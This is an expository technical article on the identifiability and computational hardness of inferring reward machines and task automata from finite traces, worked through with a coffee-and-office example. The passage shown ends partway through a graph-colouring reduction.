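# Identifiability and computational hardness of inferring task automata from finite traces

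## What is a task automaton, and what does it mean to infer one from traces?

A task automaton is a finite-state machine that specifies a task. It reads events as an agent acts, updates its internal state in response, and uses that state to determine when a reward is due. Such machines are useful in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, because the reward in many tasks depends on a sequence of events rather than a single situation. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and nobody has served it yet. An agent that ignores the history may learn never to make coffee, or to make it all the time, depending on how often people ask and how large the penalty for making it is.

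Sometimes a designer writes the automaton by hand. Otherwise, a program must infer it from records of past episodes. Computer scientists have studied how to infer automata from examples since the 1960s, long before anyone applied this to rewards. The basic difficulty is that a finite set of records usually fits many automata, and an agent that optimises the wrong one carries out a different task from the one its designer intended.

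### Events, traces and machines

An event (or label) is a symbol that the environment emits at a step, such as "entered the office". If action a takes the environment from state s to state s′, the event is L(s, a, s′), where L is the labelling function. A trace is a finite sequence of events, usually with the reward or the verdict observed along it.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on a 12 by 9 grid, where the task is to visit the coffee machine and then the office. The agent starts on square (4, 6), steps left onto the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back to (4, 6), and goes down two squares to the office at (4, 4). It receives a reward of 1 on the last step. The same walk from (4, 6) to the office would have earned nothing at the start, because the agent had not yet visited the coffee machine. No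 function of the agent's position alone can produce these rewards, so they are called non-Markovian.

The example throughout is a reduced version of this task with two events, c for entering the coffee square and o for entering the office. The agent succeeds when an o occurs after a c, which ends the episode. Traces omit steps on which neither event occurs. Thus co and oco are successes, while c, o and ooc are not.

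A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set Q of states, an initial state q₀, an alphabet Σ of events, a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for every state and event, and a set F of accepting states. To run it on a trace, start in q₀ and apply δ once for each event. The automaton accepts the trace if the run ends in F and rejects it otherwise. The traces that it accepts form its language, and a language is regular if some DFA has it. For the coffee task three states are enough:

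- State 0, the initial state: no coffee yet. Event o leads back to 0, and event c leads to 1.
- State 1, waiting: the agent has coffee. Event c leads back to 1, and event o leads to 2.
- State 2, accepting: the task is done, and the agent stays there.

A reward machine is a finite automaton over events that outputs a numerical reward on each transition. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) calls this a simple reward machine and uses the unqualified term for a more general device that outputs a whole reward function at each step. The coffee automaton becomes a reward machine if the transition from 1 to 2 outputs 1 and every other transition outputs 0. Conversely, *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turns a reward machine with finitely many reward values into a DFA that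 reads pairs of an event and a reward. The DFA accepts a sequence of pairs exactly when the machine would have output those rewards for those events. It has one more state than the reward machine, a sink for sequences containing a wrong reward. Results about inferring DFAs therefore bear on reward machines as well.

The machine restores what the agent's position lacks. Write u for the current machine state. When the environment moves from s to s′ under action a, the machine receives the event ℓ = L(s, a, s′), moves to u′ = δ(u, ℓ) and pays r = σ(u, ℓ), where σ is its output function. The reward now depends on s, a, s′ and u and on nothing earlier, so it is Markovian over the pairs (s, u). On the grid above, the agent's two visits to (4, 6) become two different situations, ((4, 6), 0) and ((4, 6), 1). Ordinary learning algorithms apply again without much change. Q-learning, for example, which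 keeps an estimate q of the future reward of each action, uses the update

q(s, u, a) ← (1 − α) q(s, u, a) + α (r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′)),

where α is the learning rate, γ the discount on later rewards, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The only difference from the textbook rule is the extra argument u.

Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine, because its memory is finite, cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how many times the agent has reached a state. This limit disappears in principle when episodes have bounded length. Xu and colleagues (in the 2020 paper) prove that every history-dependent reward with finitely many values then has a reward machine that encodes it. However, the machine in their proof has separate states for the steps of every possible trajectory, so it is closer to a lookup table than to a compact statement of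 a task.

### Fixed samples and questions

In passive inference, the learner receives a finite set of labelled traces, called a sample, and must return an automaton without asking for more. An automaton is consistent with the sample if it gives every trace the observed label. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran et al., 2019) defines the task for rewards as constructing, from pairs of event and reward sequences, a reward machine with the fewest states that reproduces every reward sequence. In its algorithm, JIRP, the agent repeatedly acts on its current hypothesis, stores any episode whose rewards contradict it, and infers a new smallest machine from the stored episodes, which is NP-hard in general. The inference is still passive, even though the agent's behaviour adds traces to the sample.

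In active inference, the learner can ask a teacher questions. Dana Angluin published the standard algorithm, L\*, in 1987. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* define the two kinds of question it uses. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a trace belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner submits an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a trace on which the automaton is wrong. Membership queries alone never suffice, because infinitely many regular languages agree with any finite set of answers, a point made in lecture notes from the University of Warsaw. With both kinds of query, L\* finds the smallest correct DFA after a number of questions polynomial in the size of that DFA and of the counterexamples.

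A reinforcement-learning agent has no such teacher, so it has to find the answers by acting. To answer a membership query, it tries to produce the queried trace and observes the reward. Gaon and Brafman's implementation lets the agent try up to k times, then marks the trace as negative if every attempt fails. That label is a guess when the agent could have produced the trace but happened not to, yet it is added to the data as if it had been observed. To answer an equivalence query, their agent searches its stored traces for a counterexample and, if it finds none, keeps acting until it encounters one. It therefore never gets confirmation that its automaton is correct, and it can keep using a wrong one until it encounters a trace that refutes it.

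### What rewards at every step add

Suppose that the coffee task produces the trace cco with the rewards 0, 0, 1. A learner that sees each reward as it arrives knows that cco is a success and that its prefixes (beginnings) c and cc were not yet successes. A sample in which every prefix of every trace is also labelled is called prefix-closed. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) explain in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* that inferring a DFA from a prefix-closed sample is the same problem as inferring a Moore machine (an automaton with an output on each state) from the outputs seen along its runs, except that those outputs do not include the initial state's. A reward machine is a Mealy machine, because its outputs are on the transitions instead, and their hardness results also apply to Mealy machines.

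Some learners see less than this. In the classical setting, the sample is a list of accepted and rejected words, with no labels for their prefixes. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) studies an intermediate case. A hidden sequence of events permanently switches the environment from one phase to another, and the learner has to infer a DFA that accepts from the moment of the switch. The agent sees only occasional evidence of which phase it is in. In the paper's medical example, symptoms can worsen only before the switch, and spontaneous recovery can happen only after it. An episode may therefore show that its shorter prefixes are rejected and its longer ones are accepted, but leave those in between unlabeled.

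All of this assumes that the labels are correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that if the rewards are noisy, two episodes can show the same events with different rewards, and then no reward machine is consistent with both. Even when noisy traces do not conflict, the inferred machine tends to become impractically large because it fits the noise. The paper proposes repeating each trace several times and estimating the average rewards before inferring any structure, which requires an agent that can reproduce traces on demand. Parac and colleagues observe that most methods also assume a perfect labelling function, and that mistakes in detecting events lead to incorrect reward machines. The coffee example assumes exact events and exact verdicts, so any uncertainty in it comes from the finite sample.

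### States as classes of histories

The meaning of a state in the automaton follows from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957. A language here is a verdict on every possible trace. Two histories x and y are equivalent if, for every trace z, the language contains both xz and yz or neither. A trace z for which the language contains only one of the two is called a distinguishing continuation.

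In the coffee task the empty trace, written ε, and the trace o are equivalent, since in both cases the agent still needs a coffee and then an office visit. The histories ε and c are not equivalent, because the continuation o turns c into a success and leaves ε without one. The history co differs from both already, with nothing added. Every history falls into one of three classes: no coffee yet, coffee but no office visit since, and success. (Continuations after success count as successes here, which is harmless, as the episode has ended.)

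No DFA for a language can have fewer states than there are classes. If two histories end in the same state, the automaton treats all their continuations alike, so histories with a distinguishing continuation must end in different states. Lecture slides by Har-Peled (2020) show how to build an automaton with exactly one state per class. Event a leads from the class of x to the class of xa, the start state is the class of the empty trace, and the accepting states are the classes whose members belong to the language. A language is therefore regular exactly when it has finitely many classes, and its smallest DFA then has one state per class and is unique up to the names of the states. A task that requires exactly as many office visits as coffee visits is not regular, because each additional coffee visit changes the number of office visits still needed, so there are infinitely many classes.

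Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that inference algorithms typically rely on this match between states and classes of histories. The smallest DFA for a given regular language is unique, and a program can compute it in polynomial time from any DFA for that language. But a sample fixes the verdict on only finitely many traces, so several smallest automata with different languages may be consistent with it.

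### From the prefix tree to a smaller machine

Suppose the sample for the coffee task contains co as a positive example and ε, c and o as negative examples. Two episodes with rewards at every step are enough to produce this sample, one that runs co and one that stops after o.

The most literal automaton for a sample is its prefix tree acceptor. It has one state for each distinct prefix of the traces, so two traces share states only until they first differ. The coffee sample gives a tree with four states, for ε, c, o and co, and only co accepts. If a sample is not prefix-closed, its tree has some states that the sample marks as neither accepting nor rejecting. In an example from *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013), the accepted words are a, abaa and bb and the rejected words are b and abb. The tree has eight states, and three of them (ε, ab and aba) are unmarked.

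The prefix tree stores the sample without generalising from it. If every transition missing from the coffee tree leads to a rejecting dead end, the resulting automaton is consistent with the sample but accepts only the trace co. An agent that visited the office before fetching and delivering the coffee would receive no reward.

State merging produces a smaller automaton by joining states of the tree. An accepting state can never merge with a rejecting one. When two states merge, the states they reach on the same event must merge too, to keep the automaton deterministic. *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (2016) describes the procedure as repeating such merges until no consistent one remains. Each merge extends verdicts to traces outside the sample. Gaon and Brafman warn that a single wrong merge can drastically change the final automaton, and that wrong merges do more damage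 the earlier they occur.

In the coffee tree, merging ε with c would force o to merge with co, which is impossible because o is a failure and co is a success. The continuation o therefore distinguishes ε from c, so the two states must stay separate. The state for o can merge with either ε or c, and nothing in the sample favours one choice over the other.

### Six tasks that fit the same sample

No two-state automaton fits the coffee sample. One state would have to accept, because co succeeds, and the initial state would have to reject. Since c and o both fail, each event would have to lead from the initial state back to itself. The trace co would then also end in the initial state, and the automaton would reject it.

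With three states the sample forces part of the structure. Call the initial state 0, the state after c state 1, and the state after co state 2. These three must differ, for the reasons given above, so c leads from 0 to 1 and o leads from 1 to 2. The episode ends in state 2, so the transitions out of it do not matter. (If episodes went on after success, those two transitions would be open as well, with three options each, and 54 machines would fit.) Two transitions remain:

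- Event o from state 0. The sample says that o fails, which rules out state 2 and leaves 0 or 1.
- Event c from state 1. No trace in the sample contains cc, so the target may be 0, 1 or 2.

Two options times three make six machines, all of the same size and all consistent with the sample. Each states a different task:

| o from 0 | c from 1 | The task in words | oo | cc | cco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
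| 0 | 1 | Enter the office at any time after the coffee square (the true task) | fails | fails | succeeds |
| 0 | 0 | Enter the office after an odd number of coffee visits; a second coffee cancels the first | fails | fails | fails |
| 0 | 2 | Enter the coffee square, then enter either place | fails | succeeds | succeeds, already at cc |
| 1 | 1 | Enter the office at any event except the first | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
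| 1 | 0 | Enter the office at an even-numbered event: the second, the fourth and so on | succeeds | fails | fails |
| 1 | 2 | Enter any two places, in any order, repeats allowed | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds, already at cc |

Only some of these look contrived. "Enter the office, but not as the first thing" is about as simple as the true task, and an agent trained on it could enter the office twice and never get the coffee. All six machines have three states, so preferring the one with the fewest does not narrow the choice.

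The three traces on the right of the table do separate them. Under the true task, oo fails, which removes the three machines in which o leads from 0 to 1. The failure of cc removes the two in which c leads from 1 to 2. The success of cco removes the two in which a second coffee leads back to 0, leaving only the true task. A learner that sees just one verdict per trace needs all three traces, because each rules out a wrong machine that the other two do not. If the learner sees rewards at every step, cco also shows the verdict on cc, so two further episodes, oo and cco, are enough.

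The seven traces are enough to identify the task among machines with three states. But a four-state machine also agrees with all seven. It rejects any episode in which the agent enters the office before the coffee square, so it differs from the true task on the trace oco.

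## Can a finite set of traces ever single out one task?

The four-state machine that agrees with all seven coffee traces belongs to an infinite series. For each whole number k ≥ 1, let the k-limit task be the coffee task with the added rule that the agent fails for good once it has entered the office k times before its first coffee. The four-state machine encodes the 1-limit task. Any k-limit task can be encoded with k + 3 states, using k states to count the early office visits and one each for waiting, success and failure.

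The shortest trace on which the k-limit task and the coffee task disagree has k + 2 events: k office visits, a coffee visit and an office visit. So if the longest trace in a sample from the coffee task has m events, the k-limit task also fits that sample whenever k is at least m.

Nothing here is special to coffee. Take any regular language that fits a sample and reverse its verdict on one trace outside the sample. The result is another regular language that fits equally well. Without some restriction on the candidates, then, no finite sample identifies a DFA. (Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction has a similar form: his invented predicate "grue" agrees with "green" on everything examined so far.)

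### A bound on the number of states

Suppose instead that the learner knows n states are enough. Only finitely many DFAs remain, and each wrong language disagrees with the true one on some trace. Taking one such trace per wrong language gives a finite sample that identifies the task. A single set of traces also works for every target, because two different languages with n-state DFAs always disagree on a short trace.

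To see how short, run the two automata side by side. Together they can be in at most n² pairs of states, and the shortest trace that leads to a pair with different verdicts never visits the same pair twice. It therefore has at most n² − 1 events. A finer count brings this down to 2n − 2:

1. Put the states of both automata, at most 2n in all, into one pool. Sort them into two groups, accepting and rejecting.
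2. Split a group whenever some continuation of one event separates two of its members. Repeat with continuations of two events, then three, and so on.
3. If one round splits nothing, no later round will. Two states that a longer continuation separates have successors that a continuation one event shorter separates, so a new split always depends on a split in the round before.
4. Each round that splits something adds at least one group. There are two groups at the start and never more than 2n, so at most 2n − 2 rounds split anything.

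Therefore, if any trace separates two initial states, a trace of at most 2n − 2 events does. For three states the bound is 4, so the verdicts on all 31 traces of up to four events over c and o are enough to identify any language that a three-state DFA accepts. For ten states the same method needs 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287 traces. A sample chosen for one target can be much smaller, as the seven coffee traces show.

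The bound on the number of states has to come from outside the sample. The first four coffee traces rule out a two-state machine, but no number of traces proves that three states are enough. The 3-limit task, which has a six-state machine, agrees with the coffee task on all 31 traces and first differs on oooco.

### Identification in the limit

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proposed identification in the limit, a weaker requirement than certainty after a finite sample. The learner receives an endless sequence of examples and states a hypothesis after each one. It identifies a language in the limit if, from some finite point on, its hypotheses are all the same and all correct. It identifies a class of languages if it does so for every language in the class, whatever the order of the examples. Gold's abstract, as reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, distinguishes two ways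 of presenting examples. A text lists the strings of the language in any order, each at least once. An informant presents every string, labeled by whether it is in the language.

With an informant, a learner can identify every regular language by a method called identification by enumeration. The learner lists all DFAs in order of size and, after each example, outputs the first one consistent with all the examples so far. Suppose the first correct DFA is at position z. Each of the z − 1 DFAs before it is wrong about some trace, and the informant will eventually label that trace, which permanently rules out the DFA. No example rules out the correct DFA, so the learner changes its hypothesis at most z − 1 times.

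Xu and colleagues' JIRP applies the same rule to reward machines. The argument also holds without automata. Mousawi and Zilles (2025), in *Positive Characteristic Sets for Relational Pattern Languages*, note that in any listed family of languages, each target has a finite labelled set that distinguishes it from all the languages before it in the list, which makes that set a characteristic sample for this learner.

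If the true task is the coffee task, this kind of learner never settles permanently on a k-limit task, because the list places those larger machines later. If the true task were the 1-limit task, the learner would keep the coffee task as its hypothesis until it saw oco fail. The learner cannot tell that it has converged, and there is no bound on how long it must wait, since the informant can delay the decisive trace arbitrarily long. An agent that never enters the office before the coffee square will never produce that trace.

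### Learning from successes alone

Gold also proved that the regular languages cannot be identified from positive examples alone. The same holds for any class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. The proof shows how a teacher can choose examples that make any given learner fail.

Let the infinite language consist of w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, and suppose that a learner identifies every language in the class.

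1. The teacher shows w₁ again and again. This is a correct text for the finite language {w₁}, so the learner must at some point guess {w₁}.
2. As soon as it does, the teacher shows w₂ and then keeps alternating between w₁ and w₂. This is now a text for {w₁, w₂}, so the learner must come to guess that language.
3. The teacher then adds w₃, waits for the guess {w₁, w₂, w₃}, and continues in the same way.
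4. In the long run the teacher has shown every string of the infinite language and nothing else, so the examples form a text for it. Yet the learner has guessed a finite language infinitely often, and so it never settled on the right one.

A learner could succeed against this teacher by guessing the infinite language at some stage and keeping that guess. But it then fails if the true language is the finite one shown up to that stage, because no further success would contradict its guess.

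The difficulty also arises when every language is infinite. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a version where each language is an infinite arithmetic progression of integers, either one-sided or two-sided. Each time the learner guesses a one-sided progression, the teacher extends the examples downwards. The k-limit tasks, together with the coffee task, give the same result for automata. Each k-limit task has infinitely many successes, including all those of the (k − 1)-limit task. A teacher can show successes without an early office visit until the learner guesses the 1-limit task, then add successes with one early visit until it guesses the 2-limit task, and so on. Together, the examples make up the successes of the coffee task, and the learner never settles on that task.

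Choosing the smallest consistent automaton does not help a learner that has only records of success. A one-state automaton that accepts every trace fits any set of successes, and no automaton is smaller. It rewards the agent for any behavior, including standing still. The prefix tree acceptor has the opposite problem because it accepts only the recorded successes. To choose an automaton between these two extremes, the learner needs an assumption about which languages are possible.

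Rewards at every step help because they also label the prefixes of each successful trace. In the coffee task, every trace that has not yet succeeded can still be extended to a success, so the successes and their prefixes together label every trace that can occur in an episode. In the 1-limit task, however, a trace that begins with o can never be extended to a success, so a learner that sees only successful episodes never sees such a trace and gets no evidence against the coffee task. In general, successful episodes alone cannot reveal that a step makes success impossible.

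### Telltales

Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which classes a learner can identify from positive examples. A telltale for a language L is a finite set T of its members such that no language in the class contains T and is at the same time a proper part of L. Once the learner has seen T, it can guess L without the risk that the truth is something smaller. A class is identifiable from positive examples if and only if each of its languages has a telltale. (For the learner to be a computer program, another program must also be able to list the telltales.)

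The learner outputs the first language in the list that contains all the examples so far and whose telltale has fully appeared among them. It eventually skips any wrong language earlier in the list, either because that language lacks a member of the true language, which will appear in time, or because it properly contains the true language, so part of its telltale lies outside the true language and never appears.

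The class containing the coffee task and every k-limit task fails the condition. Any finite set of coffee successes has a largest number of early office visits, so some k-limit task accepts the whole set but only some of the traces the coffee task accepts. Mousawi and Zilles give the standard example of such a class, which consists of the set of all words and every finite set of words.

The k-testable languages, for a fixed k and a fixed set of events, meet the condition. A trace belongs to such a language if its first k − 1 events, its last k − 1 events and every block of k successive events in it are on the language's lists of permitted ones. Traces shorter than k have a separate list. There are finitely many possible lists, so the class is finite, and every finite class has telltales. A telltale for a language L can be built by taking, for each language in the class that is strictly contained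 in L, one trace of L that the smaller language lacks. A learner for the class records the beginnings, endings, blocks and short traces that occur in the examples, and accepts the traces that it can build from them.

The coffee task is 3-testable, provided that traces stop at the first success. The four successful traces co, cco, occco and oooco are enough to learn it, without any failures. They contain the beginnings oo, oc and cc, the single ending co, and the blocks ooo, ooc, oco, occ, ccc and cco. No permitted block starts with co, so a trace has to stop at its first co. The learned automaton therefore accepts any number of office visits, followed by at least one coffee visit and then the office, which is exactly the coffee task.

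Identifying the task depends on the assumption that it is 3-testable. This assumption excludes the k-limit tasks for k ≥ 4, because three early office visits look the same as four through a window of three events. If the assumption is false, the learner infers the wrong automaton, and no later success will correct it. For example, a task might require an odd number of coffee visits before the office. The success ccco contains the beginning cc, the block cco and the ending co, so the learned automaton also accepts cco, which the task rejects.

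Whether a class has telltales can depend on details of its definition. Mousawi and Zilles study patterns such as axb, whose languages consist of all the words formed by replacing the variables with words. Some variables must be replaced with the reverse of what replaces others. If no variable may be empty, a word is never shorter than a pattern that generates it, so it belongs to only finitely many of the languages, which guarantees telltales. If variables may be empty and the alphabet has two letters, not every language in the class has a telltale.

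Outside information about the task can take the place of a narrow class. *The Value of Finite Observation in Positive-Data Learning of Multiple Context-Free Languages* (Kuriyama, 2026) gives the learner a finite-state summary of every piece of a string, for example from a DFA for a larger language that contains the target. The learner treats two pieces as interchangeable only if they have the same summary and have occurred in the same surroundings. With the summary, it identifies every language of bounded complexity for which this rule is safe. It can also succeed knowing only an upper limit on the summary's size, though the resources it needs can grow exponentially with that limit. With no limit, identification is again impossible.

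### Examples drawn from a distribution

Gold's teacher orders the examples to mislead the learner. Angluin introduced a less adversarial model in 1988, in which the examples are random draws from a probability distribution over the target language. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) describes both models.

If the learner knows how often each trace should occur under each candidate task, the absence of a trace becomes evidence. Suppose a quarter of all successes under the coffee task would begin with an office visit. Twenty independent successes without one would have a probability of 0.75²⁰, about 0.3 per cent, under that task, so the learner would have good reason to prefer the 1-limit task. If the distribution is unknown and unrestricted, successes that begin with an office visit may be arbitrarily rare, so their absence from a random sample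 proves little and the telltale condition still applies.

Even telltales guarantee identification only if the true language is among the candidates. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (2026) drops that assumption and aims to find the candidate that best fits the distribution. It proves that, for a certain class in which every language has a telltale, any deterministic learner that succeeds on all distributions matching a candidate must do badly on some distribution that matches none. On that distribution, the learner's error is near one half or above at infinitely many sample sizes.

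### Producing new successes without knowing the task

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the learner's goal from naming the language to generating new strings in it. After each example, the learner outputs one string. It generates in the limit if, from some point on, every output is a member of the target language that has not yet appeared among the examples. They proved this is possible for every countable list of infinite languages, with any teacher and only positive examples. The regular languages form such a list, so generation succeeds on the same class where identification fails.

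*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises the algorithm. At step n, the learner goes through the first n languages in the list and keeps each one that contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every language already kept. It then outputs an unseen string from the last language kept. After enough examples, the target is among the languages kept, and every language kept after it is a subset of it, so the output is valid.

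An even simpler generator works for the k-limit tasks and the coffee task. It visits the coffee square one more time than any successful trace so far, then goes to the office. This succeeds under every candidate task, so the generator is correct from the beginning without ever determining what an early office visit would do.

A generator of successful traces therefore provides less information than a task automaton. An agent that only needs to succeed can follow the generated traces, but they don't show whether any other trace succeeds, so they can't be used to decide which of a learning agent's own attempts deserve a reward. Several follow-ups measure how much of the target a generator can cover. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kalavasis and colleagues showed that a learner cannot in general learn to generate all unseen members of the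 target, and that Kleinberg and Wei showed that it can cover a positive fraction of them. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) accordingly ranks three goals from easiest to hardest as generation, generation with a guaranteed share of the target, and identification.

For any finite list of languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that there is a fixed number of distinct examples after which generation always works. No such number exists for identification, even with two candidates. If one contains all strings and the other only those of even length, a teacher can keep showing even-length strings, which fit both. Arenas and colleagues calculated how many examples generation needs. If the examples are exactly the strings that some of the candidates share, no unseen string belongs to all of those candidates, so the sample must be larger than the largest finite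 overlap. For automata with s states over two events, the overlap of N languages has an automaton with at most s^N states, which leads to an upper bound of 2 to the power s^N examples. With three states, this is 512 for two languages and a 74-digit number for five. They also constructed families of DFAs that come close to the bound, so double-exponential growth is unavoidable in general. For context-free languages, no program can compute a sufficient number, even for two candidates.

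The number of mistakes a learner makes is easier to bound than the number of examples it needs. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) reports that Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold obtained mistake bounds that are logarithmic for finite classes.

In *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit*, Li, Han and colleagues (September 2026) proved an exact condition for generation and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. The condition assigns each language a finite set of its own members, called its witness. A language is active when the sample contains its witness and nothing outside the language. Generation is possible exactly when the witnesses can be chosen so that, for every finite sample, infinitely many strings belong to every active language. Unlike a telltale, a witness doesn't have to rule out smaller languages, as long as the active languages still have infinitely many strings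 in common. The condition can fail for uncountable classes, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work with two generatable classes whose union is not generatable.

### Tasks written in temporal logic

A designer can also narrow the candidates by restricting the language in which the task is written. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is commonly used to write requirements in hardware and software verification. Its formulas describe which propositions hold at each step of a sequence, using operators such as "next" (at the following step), "eventually" (now or later), "strictly later" and "until".

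*Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) studies when a finite set of labelled examples fits only one formula, up to equivalence. Such a set uniquely characterises the formula, and any learner that stays consistent with the examples must find it. This property is stronger than having a characteristic sample, which needs to work for only one particular learner. Full LTL over finite traces has characteristic samples, by Gold's enumeration, but not unique characterisations.

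Their opening example is the requirement "eventually p". The alternatives are the requirements "p within n steps", one for each n. A trace where p holds only after n + 2 empty steps rules out the alternative for that n, but no finite set of finite traces rules out all of them. For example, if no trace in the sample is longer than 100 steps, each trace either satisfies both "reach the office eventually" and "reach the office within 100 steps" or satisfies neither. The difficulty remains with ordinary infinite traces.

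ten Cate and colleagues went through every selection of the usual operators and connectives. With at least two propositions and finite traces, unique characterisation works for exactly six maximal fragments of LTL and for the smaller fragments inside them:

| Operators and connectives allowed | Why finitely many examples suffice |
|---|---|
| strictly later, next, and, true | one example limits how deeply operators can nest |
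| eventually, strictly later, next, true | one example limits how deeply operators can nest |
| eventually, or, true, false | only finitely many different formulas exist |
| eventually, not, true, false | only finitely many different formulas exist |
| next, not | each formula is a single chain of operators, which short traces reveal |
| strictly later, not | each formula reduces to a single chain, which short traces reveal |

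The result in the first row uses the same idea as the bound on states. Each "next" or "strictly later" moves at least one step forward, so a trace of n + 1 steps on which every proposition always holds satisfies the formulas with at most n nested operators and no others. Used as a positive example, this trace leaves finitely many formulas, and each remaining rival can be removed with one more example. The ordinary "eventually" need not move forward, and combining it with "and" is enough to lose the property. Every fragment with "until" or with all the Boolean connectives also lacks it.

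The coffee task fits the first row because it requires coffee at a strictly later step and the office at a step strictly after that. Finitely many examples therefore single it out within the fragment. The fragment excludes the k-limit tasks because, without "not", no formula can forbid an office visit. But the example that limits the nesting has coffee and office both true on three successive steps, and no agent can produce it on a grid where they are different squares.

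ten Cate and colleagues also allow examples that are patterns, each standing for a whole family of finite traces. "Any number of steps without p, then p" is a positive example of "eventually p" and refutes all the rivals "p within n steps" at once. For the coffee task two patterns are enough. Every trace with a c somewhere and an o somewhere after it succeeds, and every trace made of any number of o's followed by any number of c's fails. Between them the two patterns label every possible trace, so no other task fits, whatever its size. A designer who already knows the task can write them down, but an agent cannot observe them in any finite number of episodes.

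## How hard is it to find the smallest automaton that fits?

Several of the learners described so far choose the smallest automaton that fits. Gold's enumeration finds it by trying all automata in order of size. This is feasible for the coffee sample, because a three-state automaton over two events has only 3⁶ × 2³ = 5,832 possible combinations of transitions and accepting states. A ten-state automaton has 10²⁰ × 2¹⁰, or about 10²³. The JIRP algorithm of Xu and colleagues has to find a new smallest machine every time an episode contradicts its hypothesis, so it matters whether any method can avoid this search.

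Complexity theorists state the problem as a yes-or-no question. Given a finite set of words to accept, a finite set of words to reject and a number k, is there a consistent DFA with at most k states? A fast algorithm for this question can also find the smallest size quickly, by trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The search never needs to go past the number of states in the prefix tree plus one extra state for the missing transitions.

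Checking a proposed automaton is easy, because a program only has to run it on every word. This puts the problem in NP, the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length). A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists assume that none exists, which is written P ≠ NP.

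This problem differs from minimising a DFA, which takes only polynomial time. As Pitt and Warmuth (1993) explain in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial*, minimisation has to preserve the language of a given automaton, whereas here the learner may pick any language that separates the two sets of words. For example, the smallest DFA that accepts only co has four states, but the coffee task's DFA fits the same sample with three.

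### Gold, Angluin and the case of two events

Gold and Angluin both proved in 1978 that the problem is NP-hard. Later authors cited or adapted Gold's proof to claim that the problem stays hard with only two events. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, found a gap in this argument. Gold and Angluin used Mealy machines, which can be smaller than DFAs because their verdicts are on the transitions. For instance, the language "the last event was o" needs one state as a Mealy machine and two as a DFA. A proof that depends on exact state counts for one model can therefore fail for the other.

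Two published adaptations to DFAs failed. Both were reductions from the hard problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula can be made true. Each was meant to translate every formula into a sample and a number of states, so that a DFA of that size fits the sample exactly when the formula can be made true. Lingg and colleagues refute the adaptation by Fernau and colleagues (2015) with an unsatisfiable formula of four variables and six clauses whose sample still has a consistent DFA with the permitted twelve states. They also refute the version in de la Higuera's 2010 textbook.

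Their own reduction starts from formulas in which each clause demands either that at least one of its variables (three at most) be true or that at least one be false. With m clauses and n variables they set k = m + n and use the events a and b:

1. The sample accepts the empty word and a run of k a's, and rejects every shorter run of a's. This forces the k states into a loop. The first m states stand for the clauses and the other n for the variables.
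2. Further rejected words force event b to lead from each clause's state to the state of a variable in that clause.
3. From a variable's state, b leads to the accepting state if the variable is true and to a rejecting state if it is false.
4. For each clause, the sample has a word that walks to the clause's state and then reads bb. It accepts this word if the clause wants a true variable and rejects it if the clause wants a false one.

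A consistent DFA with k states therefore exists exactly when every clause has a variable that satisfies it, so the problem is NP-complete for two events.

Pitt and Warmuth report an unpublished result of Angluin's that, if the number of events can grow, it is NP-hard to decide whether even a two-state DFA fits the traces. With only two events, there are 64 two-state automata, and a program can try them all.

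### Colouring a graph with states

Chenyi Zhang published a reduction from graph colouring in 2020, and Dumitru and colleagues restate it with a slight change. A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. A K-colouring gives each vertex one of K colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Deciding whether a graph has a K-colouring is NP-complete.

The sample has one event for each vertex and one for each edge. It accepts the empty word and rejects every word made of a single vertex event. For each edge eᵢⱼ between vertices vᵢ and vⱼ, with i < j, it accepts vᵢeᵢⱼ and rejects vⱼeᵢⱼ, so eᵢⱼ is a distinguishing continuation for vᵢ and vⱼ.

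For a triangle, with three vertices and an edge between each pair, this gives ten words:

| Verdict | Words |
|---|---|
| Accept | ε, v₁e₁₂, v₁e₁₃, v₂e₂₃ |
| Reject | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₂e₁₂, v₃e₁₃, v₃e₂₃ |

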